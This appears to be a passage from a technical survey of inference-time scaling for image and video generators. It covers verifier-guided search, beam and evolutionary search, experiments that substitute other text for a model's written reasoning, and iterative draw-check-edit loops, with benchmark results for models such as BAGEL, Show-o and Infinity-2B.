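The step verifier hardly helped. In the early steps of Show-o, most of the picture is missing and the rest is blurry, so a partial image is harder to check than a partial proof, which can be read line by line. In the late steps, candidates that share the same earlier steps look almost identical, so choosing between them makes little difference. Guo and colleagues therefore built a verifier, PARM, that first decides whether a partial image is clear enough to judge, usually between steps 8 and 12. It then drops the candidates that seem unlikely to become good images and ranks the finished images of the rest. PARM and DPO together brought the score to 0.77.

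Whether selection or DPO did better depended on the type of prompt. On position prompts ("a dog left of a chair"), Show-o succeeded 11% of the time. If every such prompt had an 11% success rate, 20 images would include a correct one 90% of the time. Selection from 20 images reached only 25%, while two rounds of DPO reached 40% with a single image. Either most position prompts had a success rate near zero or the verifier could not recognise the correct images, and the experiment can't show which. On counting prompts, selection did better, reaching 65% compared with 53% for DPO.

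All these gains may be larger on GenEval than elsewhere. Guo and colleagues removed GenEval's prompts from their training data but generated the training prompts from its six templates, so both the verifier and the generator were trained on the kind of task they were tested on.

### Searching along the denoising path

Best-of-N wastes compute because it finishes every image, including those that went wrong early. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as a tree and searches it in two standard ways. Breadth-first search denoises many candidates side by side, scores them partway through and continues from more copies of the high scorers, which other papers call particle sampling. With a deterministic sampler, all copies of a candidate would end as the same image, so the method only drops the low scorers. Depth-first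 search follows a single candidate until its score falls below a threshold, then adds noise to return to an earlier stage and tries again.

On parts of T2I-CompBench, depth-first search beat best-of-N with up to half the compute. It also used more compute on harder prompts without being told which ones were hard, because low scores trigger more retries. But the verifiers in this test were oracles, the same kinds of model that grade the benchmark.

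The paper also offers a partial remedy for verifier hacking. Zhang and colleagues steered a general image generator towards particular ImageNet classes by following a classifier's gradient, which tends to produce images that fool the classifier without showing the right object. To counter this, they used one classifier for the gradient and another to choose among candidates, and measured accuracy with a third. With eight candidates, accuracy rose from 36% with one verifier to 49% with two. Search did far better when the verifier was close to exact. A diffusion model that plans routes through large mazes succeeded more than 90% of the time with a verifier that penalises any point inside a wall.

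Existing methods already used more compute on some denoising steps than on others, but they allocated it greedily. *Verifier Threshold* (Sundaresha, Haridas and colleagues, 2025) reallocates compute automatically and reaches the same GenEval score as the best earlier method in a quarter to half the time.

Particle sampling has a weakness of its own, which is that it can only multiply candidates that were in the first batch. He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, add mutation. Their method, EvoSearch, keeps a few of the best candidates unchanged in each generation and picks further parents by small tournaments: it takes a few candidates at random and the best of them becomes a parent. It then alters each parent's starting noise:

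child = √(1 − β²) · parent + β · fresh noise

The squares of the two weights add to 1, so the child has the same variance as ordinary starting noise and the generator can use it normally. A small β keeps the child close to its parent, and a large one explores more widely. Later generations mutate half-denoised images instead, which saves repeating the early steps. Mutation works because neighbouring noises tend to give images of similar quality, as He and colleagues found.

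Because each draw in such a search depends on the scores of earlier draws, N draws can make an image more than N times as likely, which exceeds the limit on best-of-N from the previous section. The generator still learns nothing, since the same frozen network finishes every image.

He and colleagues report that EvoSearch lifted Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old model with fewer than a billion parameters, above GPT-4o's image generator in about 30 seconds per prompt. That comparison rests on the scores that guided the search, so it is weak evidence about the pictures themselves. Their video experiments allow a better test. VideoReward, a learned score for looks, motion and match with the prompt, guided the search, and EvoSearch beat best-of-N on it by 33% with Wan 1.3B and by 24% with HunyuanVideo, a model ten times as large. Percentages mean little on this score, which can be negative. The results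 on measures that the search never saw are more useful:

| Method | Wan 1.3B, average | Wan 1.3B, physics | HunyuanVideo, average | HunyuanVideo, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 46.6 | 64.4 | 47.6 | 56.1 |
| Best-of-N | 47.0 | 56.1 | 45.9 | 47.6 |
| Particle sampling | 45.4 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| EvoSearch | 48.7 | 57.5 | 49.5 | 61.5 |

Best-of-N lowered both models' physics scores by more than eight points, and VideoReward doesn't measure physics. EvoSearch gained about two points on average, though it also lowered Wan's physics score by seven points. Human annotators preferred EvoSearch's videos to those from the other two search methods, which is stronger evidence than any of the automatic scores. Its images for a single prompt varied about twice as much as those from best-of-N.

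### Why discrete tokens suit search

Autoregressive models can reuse work with less compute. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) used Infinity-2B, which generates an image in 13 scales, from a coarse grid to a fine one. The network produces all the tokens of a scale in one pass.

The experiments used beam search, a standard method from language generation. In the middle setting, the system keeps three partial images. At each scale it draws five continuations of each, completes all 15 images, scores them and keeps the three partial images that led to the highest-scoring ones. Over 13 scales the verifier scores 195 images. Drawing 195 separate images would take 195 × 13 = 2,535 passes through the network. Beam search takes 15 × (13 + 12 + … + 1) = 1,365, because the network stores its internal results for the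 scales already drawn and computes only the remaining ones.

Discrete tokens help in two ways. First, a scale never changes once it is drawn, so the system computes it only once and keeps a good choice, whereas a diffusion model revises the whole image at every step. Second, the next scale is drawn at random, so one partial image can be completed in many ways. A half-denoised image in a deterministic sampler has only one possible result, so diffusion methods have to add noise to create alternatives. Riise and colleagues also avoid the blur that made the step verifier fail on Show-o, because their verifier scores only finished images.

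This saves compute only in the generator. The verifier still scores all 195 images, which takes about 5 seconds with ImageReward (25 milliseconds each) and more than a minute and a half with LLaVA-OneVision (500 milliseconds each). By comparison, Infinity-2B generates one image in 0.8 seconds.

Beam search raised Infinity-2B's GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.83. On T2I-CompBench the average gain was 0.11, compared with 0.06 for FLUX.1-dev in Ma and colleagues' experiments, and the smaller Infinity-2B with search matched or beat FLUX.1-dev in every category.

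The title claims more than this comparison supports. Riise and colleagues used LLaVA-OneVision to guide their model but compared it with FLUX.1-dev's ensemble results, which were not its best. When ImageReward guides both models, theirs gains about 0.09 on average and FLUX.1-dev about 0.07, though FLUX.1-dev gains more on spatial relations. The FLUX.1-dev search was also plain best-of-N, without the pruning and mutation that later diffusion methods use. Riise and colleagues note that function evaluations are not directly comparable between the two architectures. Reusing partial pictures saves compute within an autoregressive model, but nobody has yet shown that autoregressive models gain more from search than diffusion models using the best available methods.

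### Cheaper and earlier checks

Most search papers count only the generator's function evaluations. This is misleading for generators that draw an image in one step, because the verifier takes most of the time. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) measures the total time to generate and check a candidate with SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator. With a standard verifier, a decoder turns the generator's compressed output into pixels, which are then encoded again for a small language model that judges the image. This process takes 277 milliseconds per candidate, including generation. The paper's verifier uses the generator's hidden state at the seventh of its 20 layers, skipping the remaining layers, the decoding and the re-encoding. This reduces the total to 102 milliseconds, a saving of 63.3%.

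The time saved leaves room for more candidates. In 550 milliseconds, the standard verifier can choose between two images and reaches 75.4% on GenEval, while the hidden-state verifier can choose among four and reaches 78.1%. The choice of layer matters a lot. In a test with twice the time, a verifier that used the first layer did no better than a single unselected image, because the state there is still close to noise, and one that used the last layer scored four points lower than one that used the seventh. The result is limited because GenEval's own evaluator supplied the labels for training the verifier, and each generator needs a newly trained one. On a second generator, PixArt-α-DMD, the hidden-state verifier scored at most half a point higher than the standard one, and lower at some time budgets.

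*dMLLM-TTS* (2026) needs no separate verifier because it uses a model that can both read and generate images to check its own output. But a model that gets "left of" wrong when it generates an image may well get it wrong again when it checks.

*From Scale to Speed* (2026) finds a similar problem in image editing, where judges that look at blurry previews discard candidates that would have turned out well. Yu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) avoid previews in *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing*. After 6 of 28 denoising steps, their system estimates the final result in compressed form and compares it with the original picture patch by patch. The patches that differ most form a map of where the edit will happen. If the instruction is to remove a hat and the map covers the sky, the seed is bad. A vision-language model scores the map, and the system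 stops sampling once four candidates pass. The model sometimes gave high scores to empty maps, which mean that the edit would change nothing, so Yu and colleagues added a rule that sets those scores to zero.

Most requests need only one round, which runs eight candidates for 6 steps and four of them for the remaining 22, a total of 136 function evaluations. On GEdit-Bench, which has 606 real editing requests and uses GPT-4.1 to grade the edits out of ten, the average was 162 evaluations per request, against 896 for best-of-32. The overall grade was 7.08, compared with 6.64 for best-of-32 and 6.10 for a single attempt by the same editing model, FLUX.1 Kontext. The 162 evaluations don't include calls to the judge.

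### Where the gains flatten

| What grows | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps per draft, SiT-XL (Ma and colleagues) | ImageNet scores | Little gain beyond 50 NFEs |
| Denoising steps, SANA-Sprint (Bucciarelli and colleagues) | GenEval | 71.6% at 1 step, 74.0% at 8, 72.2% at 20, 71.4% at 30 |
| Images in random search, Infinity-2B (Riise and colleagues) | ImageReward | 0.94 for 1, 1.41 for 54, 1.48 for 195, 1.52 for 390 |
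| Images in beam search, Infinity-2B (Riise and colleagues) | ImageReward | 1.46 for 54, 1.59 for 195, 1.68 for 390 |
| Best-of-N and particle sampling, FLUX.1-dev (He and colleagues) | ImageReward and CLIPScore | Flat after about 10,000 NFEs |
| Maximum number of seeds in editing (Yu and colleagues) | GEdit-Bench grade | 7.00 for 8, 7.04 for 16, 7.08 for 32 |

Ma and colleagues found that the gains from adding denoising steps level off sooner than the gains from trying more seeds. But random search over seeds gets most of its gain from the first few dozen images. Riise and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and found that the expected best score rises with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling adds about the same amount. The same verifiers selected and scored the images, so these gains are an upper bound on the real improvement.

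The advantage of a faster verifier also shrinks as time increases. The hidden-state verifier led the standard one on GenEval by 2.7 points at 550 milliseconds, 1.7 at 1,100 and 0.5 at 1,650.

The verifier causes some of the remaining failures. When Riise and colleagues used ImageReward to pick the best of 195 images, the score for spatial relations went from 0.26 to 0.27. When they used LLaVA-OneVision instead, it reached 0.36, so the image generator was producing better layouts that ImageReward did not select.

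Other failures seem to come from the generator, and sampling more images from a model that counts poorly helps less than using a model that counts better. SANA-Sprint gets 56% of GenEval's counting prompts right with one image. Choosing among 15 images raises that to 67%, no better than the standard verifier does with six. In the same 1,650 milliseconds, the related multi-step model SANA-1.5 generates one image and gets 77% right.

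Changing the prompt can help more than adding seeds. Yu and colleagues' editing system also has a language model rewrite each instruction in plainer words, and tries these versions alongside the original. Without the rewriting, the grade falls from 7.08 to 6.82, a drop three times as large as the gain from raising the maximum number of seeds from 8 to 32.

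## Substitution experiments: what written reasoning adds to an image

A think block works much like the rewritten instructions in the editing experiments above, except that the model itself rewrites the prompt before it draws. Most of the evidence that this helps comes from one simple kind of test.

### Reasoning on, reasoning off

The usual test is to run one model on the same prompts with and without a think block. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025), the paper that introduced BAGEL, reports that the think block raised the model's WISE score from 0.52 to 0.70. BAGEL's block contains a sentence or two on what the picture should show, followed by a "refined prompt" that describes the image in detail. The block also raised the model's score from 6.1 to 11.9 on RISEBench, an editing benchmark whose instructions require the model to work out the effect of time, cause,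 space or logic on a picture.

*ThinkGen* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains for a system that joins an 8-billion-parameter language model to a separate diffusion renderer. With reasoning on, its score rose from 0.55 to 0.76 on WISE and from 3.6 to 13.0 on RISEBench. Reinforcement learning on the language model, with the renderer frozen, produced the 0.76, but the same trained system scored 0.54 with reasoning off, so the gain came from the written reasoning. Fine-tuning the renderer on 10,000 examples of similar prompts raised the WISE score only from 0.55 to 0.58.

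Reasoning helps much less when the prompt already says what to draw. It raised ThinkGen's GenEval score by only one point. It lowered BAGEL's by three, by Jiao and colleagues' measurements, and reduced the share of words BAGEL spelled correctly in a test of written text from 35% to 11%.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. *TorchUMM* (2026), a shared codebase for evaluating unified models, gives BAGEL without reasoning a score of 0.40 on WISE, while BAGEL's developers reported 0.52. This gap is two-thirds as large as the reported gain from reasoning, so comparing a score with reasoning from one paper to a score without it from another is weak evidence of how much reasoning helps.

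Even when both scores come from the same protocol, the comparison doesn't explain the gain. Switching on the think block gives the renderer a hundred or more extra words, which may resemble the detailed captions it was trained on. They may also supply a fact missing from the prompt or a plan for the composition. Prompt rewriting that isn't presented as reasoning can also improve scores. BAGEL's GenEval score rises from 0.82 to 0.88 when a separate language model expands the prompts.

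### Swapping the text

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) separated these explanations by substitution in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*. (A different Xu led the work on Restart sampling.) They let BAGEL write its think block, then replaced the contents with other text and kept the prompt, sampler and seeds the same, so any change in the image comes from the text.

The experiments used 215 WISE prompts. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 3,110 images against the benchmark's explanation of what each should show, without seeing the think block. It gave 0 if the image didn't show the subject, 1 if it showed the subject partly or with clear errors, and 2 if the image was right. BAGEL scored 0.87 with no think block.

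One replacement was filler, general remarks about soft lighting and clean composition repeated to match the length of BAGEL's own text. Another was a sentence about the subject, at most 30 words long, written by Qwen3-8B, a language model with no connection to the generator. The last was the reference description, the benchmark's own explanation.

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other systems. One is T2I-R1, an autoregressive generator whose developers trained its written reasoning with reinforcement learning. In the other, Qwen3-8B writes a plan for SDXL, an older diffusion model that stays frozen. The table gives the change in score relative to the same generator with no added text.

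| Text given to the renderer | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Qwen3-8B with SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler of the same length | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| The system's own reasoning | +0.40 | +0.27 | +0.18 |
| Subject's name, from Qwen3-8B | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| One sentence, from Qwen3-8B | +0.34 | +0.41 | +0.30 |
| Reference description | +0.64 | +0.76 | +0.41 |

Extra length alone does not raise the score. BAGEL's own reasoning averages 131 words, and filler of that length slightly lowers the score. The outside sentence, about 30 words long, does as well as the full reasoning. On the prompts that have both, the difference is −0.04 with a standard error of 0.04. On the other two systems, the sentence scored 0.13 and 0.11 higher than the system's own text. With a second judge from a different model family, those differences were 0.00 and 0.05, so Xu and colleagues claim only that the sentence is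 as good.

The result for the reference description needs more caution, because the judge scores each image against the same description the renderer was given. Two human annotators who compared 40 prompts saw almost no advantage for it. They put BAGEL's own reasoning at +0.56 and the reference description at +0.59, while the judge put them at +0.33 and +0.70 on the same prompts. Both the annotators and the judge found that filler didn't help. It is safer to conclude that 37 correct words help about as much as 131 words of the model's own reasoning.

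*T2I-R1* (2025) reported a 19% gain on WISE, and the substitution study confirms that the model's reasoning helps. But a sentence from outside the model helps at least as much. T2I-R1 is instructed to describe only what the prompt states, which is a poor fit for WISE because its prompts don't name their subjects.

### Naming the subject

Much of the gain depends on whether the text correctly identifies what to draw. For a prompt about a bird that embodies French heritage, BAGEL's reasoning described a spaniel in a palace. Replacing that reasoning with the reference description corrected the image.

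To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues asked BAGEL to name what each prompt describes, in at most twelve words. It was right on 92 of 175 prompts. They then measured the gains separately for the prompts it got right and those it got wrong.

| Text given to BAGEL's renderer | Subject named correctly (92 prompts) | Subject named wrongly (83 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL's own name for the subject | +0.33 | +0.05 |
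| BAGEL's own reasoning | +0.55 | +0.21 |
| Reference description | +0.67 | +0.56 |

BAGEL named each subject once, before the researchers chose any replacement text, so the replacement could not affect which group a prompt fell into. For prompts whose subject BAGEL named correctly, images drawn from the name scored 0.33 higher than images drawn without it. Using the images drawn without a name for all prompts as the baseline would inflate the gain to 0.39, because the prompts BAGEL can name are also easier to draw without a name (0.94, against 0.87 for all prompts).

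Reasoning also doesn't help on prompts that the generator already gets right. Xu and colleagues sorted the prompts by how BAGEL did on one seed with no think block, then measured the gains on a second seed. Using the same images for both would exaggerate the gains, since a prompt that failed through bad luck tends to do better next time. On the 89 prompts that had failed, BAGEL's own reasoning added 0.61 and the reference description added 0.99. On the 60 that had succeeded, the changes were −0.07 and 0.00.

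BAGEL names the subject least accurately in the chemistry category. Its own name for the subject has an effect of −0.02 there, compared with +0.78 for the reference description. The renderer can use the information in that description, but the model that writes the think block doesn't have it.

### Text that never reaches the renderer

The gain from the planner's own text is smallest for SDXL because its text encoder reads only the first K tokens of its input. That is, E(u) = E(u₁…u_K) for every text u. Text after token K has no effect, so two prompts with the same first K tokens give the renderer the same input and, with the same seed, the same image. Xu and colleagues call this property truncation nullity, and it makes claims about plans easy to test.

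SDXL's encoder, CLIP, accepts at most 77 tokens. Qwen3-8B's plans had a median length of 117 tokens, and 93% of them exceeded that limit. Xu and colleagues cut each plan to 75 tokens and generated the images again with the same seeds. The average score changed by 0.002, and 272 of the 286 images were byte-for-byte identical to the originals.

The part of each plan that reaches SDXL is mostly the subject. Half of the plans name the subject within the first three tokens, and all of them do within 37. The composition comes later, so SDXL receives little of it. This explains why a 19-word name helps SDXL nearly as much as a 112-word plan (+0.14 and +0.18).

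When the planner, Qwen3-8B, was given one added clause stating the length limit, it wrote plans with a median of 47 tokens, and the gain rose from 0.18 to 0.28. But a single sentence naming the subject and a few details achieved a gain of 0.30, which is statistically the same. Xu and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence, since a plan with useful content beyond the subject should have outperformed the single sentence once all of it reached the renderer.

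That conclusion applies only to what the judge scores, which is whether the right thing appears in the image. A better arrangement of the same thing earns no extra points. SDXL is also an old model, and renderers that accept longer prompts, such as BAGEL, don't lose the end of a plan as it does.

### Colours, counts and positions

GenEval tests composition more directly. On 335 of its prompts, Xu and colleagues found that BAGEL's reasoning raised accuracy from 88.0% to 90.4%. A think block that restated the requirements in a fixed form did equally well. Position improved most, from 84.8% to 91.4%. Counting, by far the weakest category, rose only from 44.7% to 47.4%.

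These figures differ from those of Jiao and colleagues, who found that BAGEL's position score fell from 0.64 to 0.52 with reasoning. Xu and colleagues used their own version of GenEval with a different object detector, which may explain the difference. Reasoning doesn't help BAGEL much on such prompts in either study.

Another experiment tested which parts of a plan appear in the image. Xu and colleagues wrote 20 scenes with vague prompts, such as "A photo of a kitchen windowsill", and plans that filled in four details: the colour of an object, the number of objects, a left-right arrangement, and an object that must be absent. They generated three images per scene, and a vision model checked each detail. They then moved the same sentences from the think block to the prompt, to check whether the think block itself was the obstacle. The table gives the share of BAGEL's images that had the requested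 detail.

| Detail | Not mentioned | Stated in the think block | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 22% | 80% | 95% |
| Number of objects | 18% | 35% | 43% |
| Left-right arrangement | 55% | 57% | 70% |
| Absence of an object | 83% | 70% | 73% |

Changing a colour in the written plan changes the image, but changing a count has little effect. Editing the plan to ask for five objects instead of two made images with five only 10 percentage points more common. A cat was more likely to appear when the text said that there was no cat than when it didn't mention one. Instructions work slightly better in the prompt than in the think block, but moving them there doesn't fix counting. The generator itself is weak at counting and at leaving objects out. With 60 images per cell, only the colour effect is large enough to measure precisely.

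T2I-R1 and SDXL show the same split between colour and count. T2I-R1 is unusually sensitive to wording. When Xu and colleagues rephrased a plan without changing its meaning, T2I-R1's colour score fell by 37 points, compared with 10 for BAGEL. They also checked the truncation result by putting 71 words of general remarks before the four sentences. SDXL's colour score fell from 67% to 20%, about what it gets when the plan leaves out colour, while BAGEL's did not fall.

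BAGEL rarely writes such details by itself. Its think blocks for the same 20 scenes contained no left-right relations and only two mentions of a number.

### When the answer has to be worked out

Xu and colleagues measure how much a think block helps once it has been written. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether the model had to reason to write it, and they offer a small test. Qwen3-8B named the subject of 49.3% of the WISE prompts when it answered directly and 53.5% when it first wrote about 149 words of reasoning. The reasoning corrected 29 wrong answers but made 20 right ones wrong. WISE mostly tests recall, though, and thinking for longer won't supply a fact the model doesn't know.

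Tasks that need several steps give a different result. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on prompts that asked for, say, as many erasers as the result of 3 − 2, or the animal that a letter stands for under invented rules. Every numerical answer was below seven, so that errors in counting objects would not be mistaken for errors in arithmetic. Without written reasoning, BAGEL succeeded on 3% of the prompts, and none of the other three models did better than 5%. With reasoning, BAGEL succeeded on 51%. Rewording the prompt could supply these answers only if the writer worked them out first.

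The gain shrank as the problems got longer. BAGEL with reasoning got 60% of the one-step arithmetic prompts right, 44% of the next level and 23% of the hardest. Niu and colleagues also tried to train the reasoning into the generator. They collected correct images that BAGEL had made with a think block, deleted the reasoning, and fine-tuned BAGEL to go straight from prompt to image. Its accuracy on one-step arithmetic without a think block rose from 7% to 29%, about half its accuracy with one.

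*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to a substitution experiment on this kind of task. Its 2,000 prompts require the model to trace code, do arithmetic in a story, rearrange objects, follow changes to an object, or work out which letters to display. Eight unified models drew each image in three ways: directly from the prompt; after a think block, with the prompt and all the reasoning still in context; and from the refined prompt at the end of that same think block alone. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models on a subset of 500 prompts.

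| Model | Direct | Prompt and whole think block | Refined prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.2% |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 14.4% |

All eight models did best with the refined prompt alone. The full think block contains the refined prompt, so BAGEL had often worked out the right answer and then drawn something else. The gain from using the refined prompt alone was largest for displaying letters, where BAGEL's score rose from 11% to 86%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rest of the think block distracts the renderer. If a story begins with five apples and someone eats two, the word "five" is still in the text the model draws from. WISE prompts contain fewer misleading details of this kind, which may be why BAGEL's full think block did so well on them.

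This supports the view that a renderer treats text as a description of the picture and does not follow it as an argument. It also shows that the usual comparison, switching reasoning on and off, can understate the value of the text that reasoning produces. On these tasks, reasoning improved BAGEL's score by 11 points in that comparison, while the text it produced was worth 56.

ThinkGen's design avoids part of the problem by giving the renderer only the language model's output after the marker that ends the reasoning. In an early stage of training, removing the text before the marker raised ThinkGen's WISE score from 0.31 to 0.46. The think blocks were empty at that stage, so the gain came from removing the system's instructions and the original prompt.

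### Shorter reasoning

If the renderer needs only a short description, most of a think block should be unnecessary. Gu, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this on T2I-R1 in *Improving Chain-of-Thought Efficiency for Autoregressive Image Generation*. They deleted sentences from its reasoning by hand and found that the images were often just as good. They then trained the model with a reward that penalized long reasoning, and relaxed the penalty for prompts where its images scored badly.

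The penalty cut the average length of the text, including the prompt, by 54%, from 93 words to 42. Quality held up or improved slightly, with GenEval rising from 78.5% to 80.7% and T2I-CompBench from 52.6 to 53.4. One example shows that long reasoning can hurt. For the prompt "six vases", the original model described five vases individually and drew seven. The model with the penalty wrote one sentence about six vases on a wooden table, and its image scored higher.

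The time saved is small because drawing the image takes about 29 of the 35 seconds. On some prompts, the model did better without reasoning. Gu and colleagues found that reasoning helped more often with unusual shapes such as "pentagonal" than with simple words such as "big".

Nobody in these image studies has found a use for the thousands of tokens that DeepSeek-R1 spends on a hard problem.

### Separate planners

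One model can write the description of an image and another can draw it. *R2I-Bench* (2025) compares this arrangement with using a single model for both, on 3,068 prompts that require some inference. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, a diffusion model with 2 billion parameters, scored 0.45 alone and 0.58 when GPT-4o rewrote the prompts. Janus-Pro, a unified model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.38.

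The gain varied by task, much as Xu and colleagues' results would suggest. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.76 on prompts about cause and effect and from 0.54 to 0.75 on common sense, but only from 0.19 to 0.22 on mathematical prompts. Given "Nineteen brown dogs and seventeen grey dogs", GPT-4o wrote a fuller description, but the renderer still drew the wrong number of dogs. Selection also helped little on this benchmark. PARM, the verifier that greatly improved Show-o on GenEval, raised Show-o's score here only from 0.36 to 0.38.

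GPT-4o also wrote most of the prompts in *R2I-Bench* and their scoring questions, and graded the images. Its rewritten prompts may therefore match those questions more closely than another planner's would, which probably inflates the gain somewhat.

*T2I-ReasonBench* (2025) also finds that open generators improve substantially when a language model does the reasoning first, which narrows their gap to proprietary ones. In *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025), rewriting prompts with OpenAI's o3 raised weaker generators' scores by more than 20 points. However, GPT-Image and Google's Nano Banana, which the paper classes as unified models, beat most competitors without gaining much from rewriting. The paper takes this as a sign that one model should do both the reasoning and the drawing.

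This comparison is inconclusive because both systems are closed products that may rewrite prompts internally. Yang and colleagues excluded Nano Banana Pro from their study because they couldn't tell whether it was a single model. Among the open systems, whose construction is known, the evidence favours separate planners on tasks that need knowledge, and no arrangement does well at counting.

All these planners give the renderer ordinary prose. *StruVis* (Lyu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead trained language models to list the objects, with their positions and relations, in a machine-readable format during their reasoning, and then write a final prompt. With FLUX.1-dev as the renderer, this scored 0.65 on WISE, against 0.56 to 0.58 for reasoning in plain text. The gain may not come from the format itself. On *T2I-ReasonBench*, the smaller of the two base models got 62.4% right when it was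 trained only on examples of the new format, the same as with plain text. It reached 73.2% after reinforcement learning was added.

The renderer in *StruVis* receives only the prompt written from the list. Xu and colleagues did not test systems that pass coordinates directly to the renderer. They expect their findings not to hold for such systems, because a box around each of five cars doesn't have to pass through a text encoder.

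## Correction experiments: drawing, checking and redrawing

A think block ends before the image begins, so it can't correct a mistake in the drawing. The nearest equivalent to a language model revising its own working is a loop in which a generator draws a picture, a critic (usually a vision-language model) compares it with the prompt and describes any errors, and an editor changes the picture. The loop repeats until the critic accepts the result or the compute runs out. Unlike in best-of-N or a search over starting noise, each round can build on the previous picture.

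That should help most when a prompt has many requirements. Suppose a generator meets each of seven requirements 60% of the time, independently. Then 2.8% of its images meet all seven, and a batch of 16 has a 37% chance of including one that does. But the average image misses about three requirements, so three good edits would fix it.

### Loops built from separate models

*Reflect-DiT* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2025), an early system, pairs a small critic with SANA-1.0, a diffusion model with 1.6 billion parameters. In each round the generator draws a new image instead of editing the last one. An added network gives it up to three of its earlier images and the critic's notes on them, such as that there are four dogs when there should be five. To train the system, the researchers generated 20 images for each of 6,000 prompts and used object detectors to fill in the notes from templates.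 The generator then learned to produce a correct image from incorrect ones and their notes.

SANA-1.0 scored 0.62 on GenEval with one image, 0.75 with the best of 20 images and 0.81 with at most 20 rounds of Reflect-DiT. The larger SANA-1.5 needed the best of 2,048 images to reach 0.80. These results overstate the benefit of Reflect-DiT, because its training prompts came from GenEval's templates and its feedback came from the kind of detector used to score GenEval.

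Image editors have since become good enough to use without any such training. Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, combined existing generators and editors with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic. After each picture, the critic can accept it, have it edited, return to the previous picture and have that edited differently, or start again. For the prompt "A mouse hidden by a key", the first picture showed the mouse holding the key, and moving the mouse behind the key took three edits.

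The researchers also split a fixed number of image calls between independent samples and rounds of correction. The table shows Qwen-Image's accuracy on prompts from the ConceptMix benchmark that combine five to seven concepts.

| Image calls | Independent samples, best one kept | One chain of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 60.0% |
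| 16 | 52.1% | 69.2% |

Two chains of eight rounds did about as well as one chain of 16 (69.6%). Correction didn't help with colour and texture on T2I-CompBench, where Qwen-Image already scored above 92 out of 100 with independent samples. Human raters compared images for 150 prompts and preferred the corrected one 58.7% of the time, a smaller advantage than the accuracy figures suggest. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 74.0% when Gemini Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic, and fell to 66.3% with the open model Qwen3-VL-32B.

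### One model in every role

*UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained BAGEL to draw, check and edit images by itself, as a language model writes, checks and revises its own reasoning.

The researchers made the training data with a loop of separate models. Llama 4 wrote 20,000 prompts, and FLUX Pro drew a first picture for each. Qwen3-VL checked the picture, wrote out its reasoning about what was missing, and gave an instruction to an image editor, either FLUX.1 Kontext or Qwen-Image-Edit. The loop repeated until Qwen3-VL accepted the picture. The researchers discarded runs longer than eight rounds and runs whose last picture matched the prompt less closely than one of the first three. They also removed edits that were irrelevant to the prompt or barely changed the picture. About 12,000 runs remained, and fine-tuning BAGEL on them took 700 GPU-hours.

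At test time, BAGEL draws, checks and redraws the images itself, and the researchers fix the number of images, C, in advance. If the model tries to stop early, they block the token that ends its output and add "Let's edit the image" to make it continue. If it draws more than C images, they use the one from round C. Runs averaged 3.6 rounds in training and 4.7 at test time, which Chen and colleagues present as generalization beyond the training data. But the training data included runs of up to eight rounds, so only the forced runs of nine and ten rounds were longer than any in training.

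They compared these chains with best-of-N, using the same number of images for both. For best-of-N, HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer, picked the best sample. The budget was ten images, or four per instruction on ImgEdit, which gives the model three editing instructions in a row. OneIG-Bench tests generation from prompts, CompBench tests edits to several objects, and MIRA tests visual reasoning. The best-of-N scores in the table are calculated from the percentage leads the paper reports.

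| Benchmark | BAGEL | BAGEL with written reasoning only | Best-of-N | UniT | UniT's lead over best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneIG-Bench (0 to 1) | 0.764 | 0.790 | 0.80 | 0.843 | 4.85% |
| CompBench (0 to 1) | 0.936 | 0.956 | 0.95 | 0.988 | 3.89% |
| ImgEdit (human ratings, 0 to 10) | 1.31 | 1.92 | 2.5 | 4.26 | 71.77% |
| MIRA (% correct) | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 33.72% |

On OneIG-Bench, four rounds of correction matched the best of ten samples. Best-of-N stopped improving after a few images, while the correction chains kept improving up to ten, the most that fit in GPU memory. Written reasoning without correction achieved about a third of UniT's gain over BAGEL on this benchmark.

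The image count leaves out the text the model writes and the compute used to rank the samples. Samples can also be generated in parallel, whereas rounds must run in sequence. The choice of verifier probably widens the gap on MIRA, since a model of people's taste in images is poorly suited to picking the one that helps solve a puzzle. The lead there is three points on a test where GPT-5 scores 16.5%. The OneIG-Bench result is better evidence for the loop, and the ImgEdit result shows mainly that a model needs to remember earlier pictures when later instructions refer to them. Without that memory, UniT's ImgEdit score fell to 2.45.

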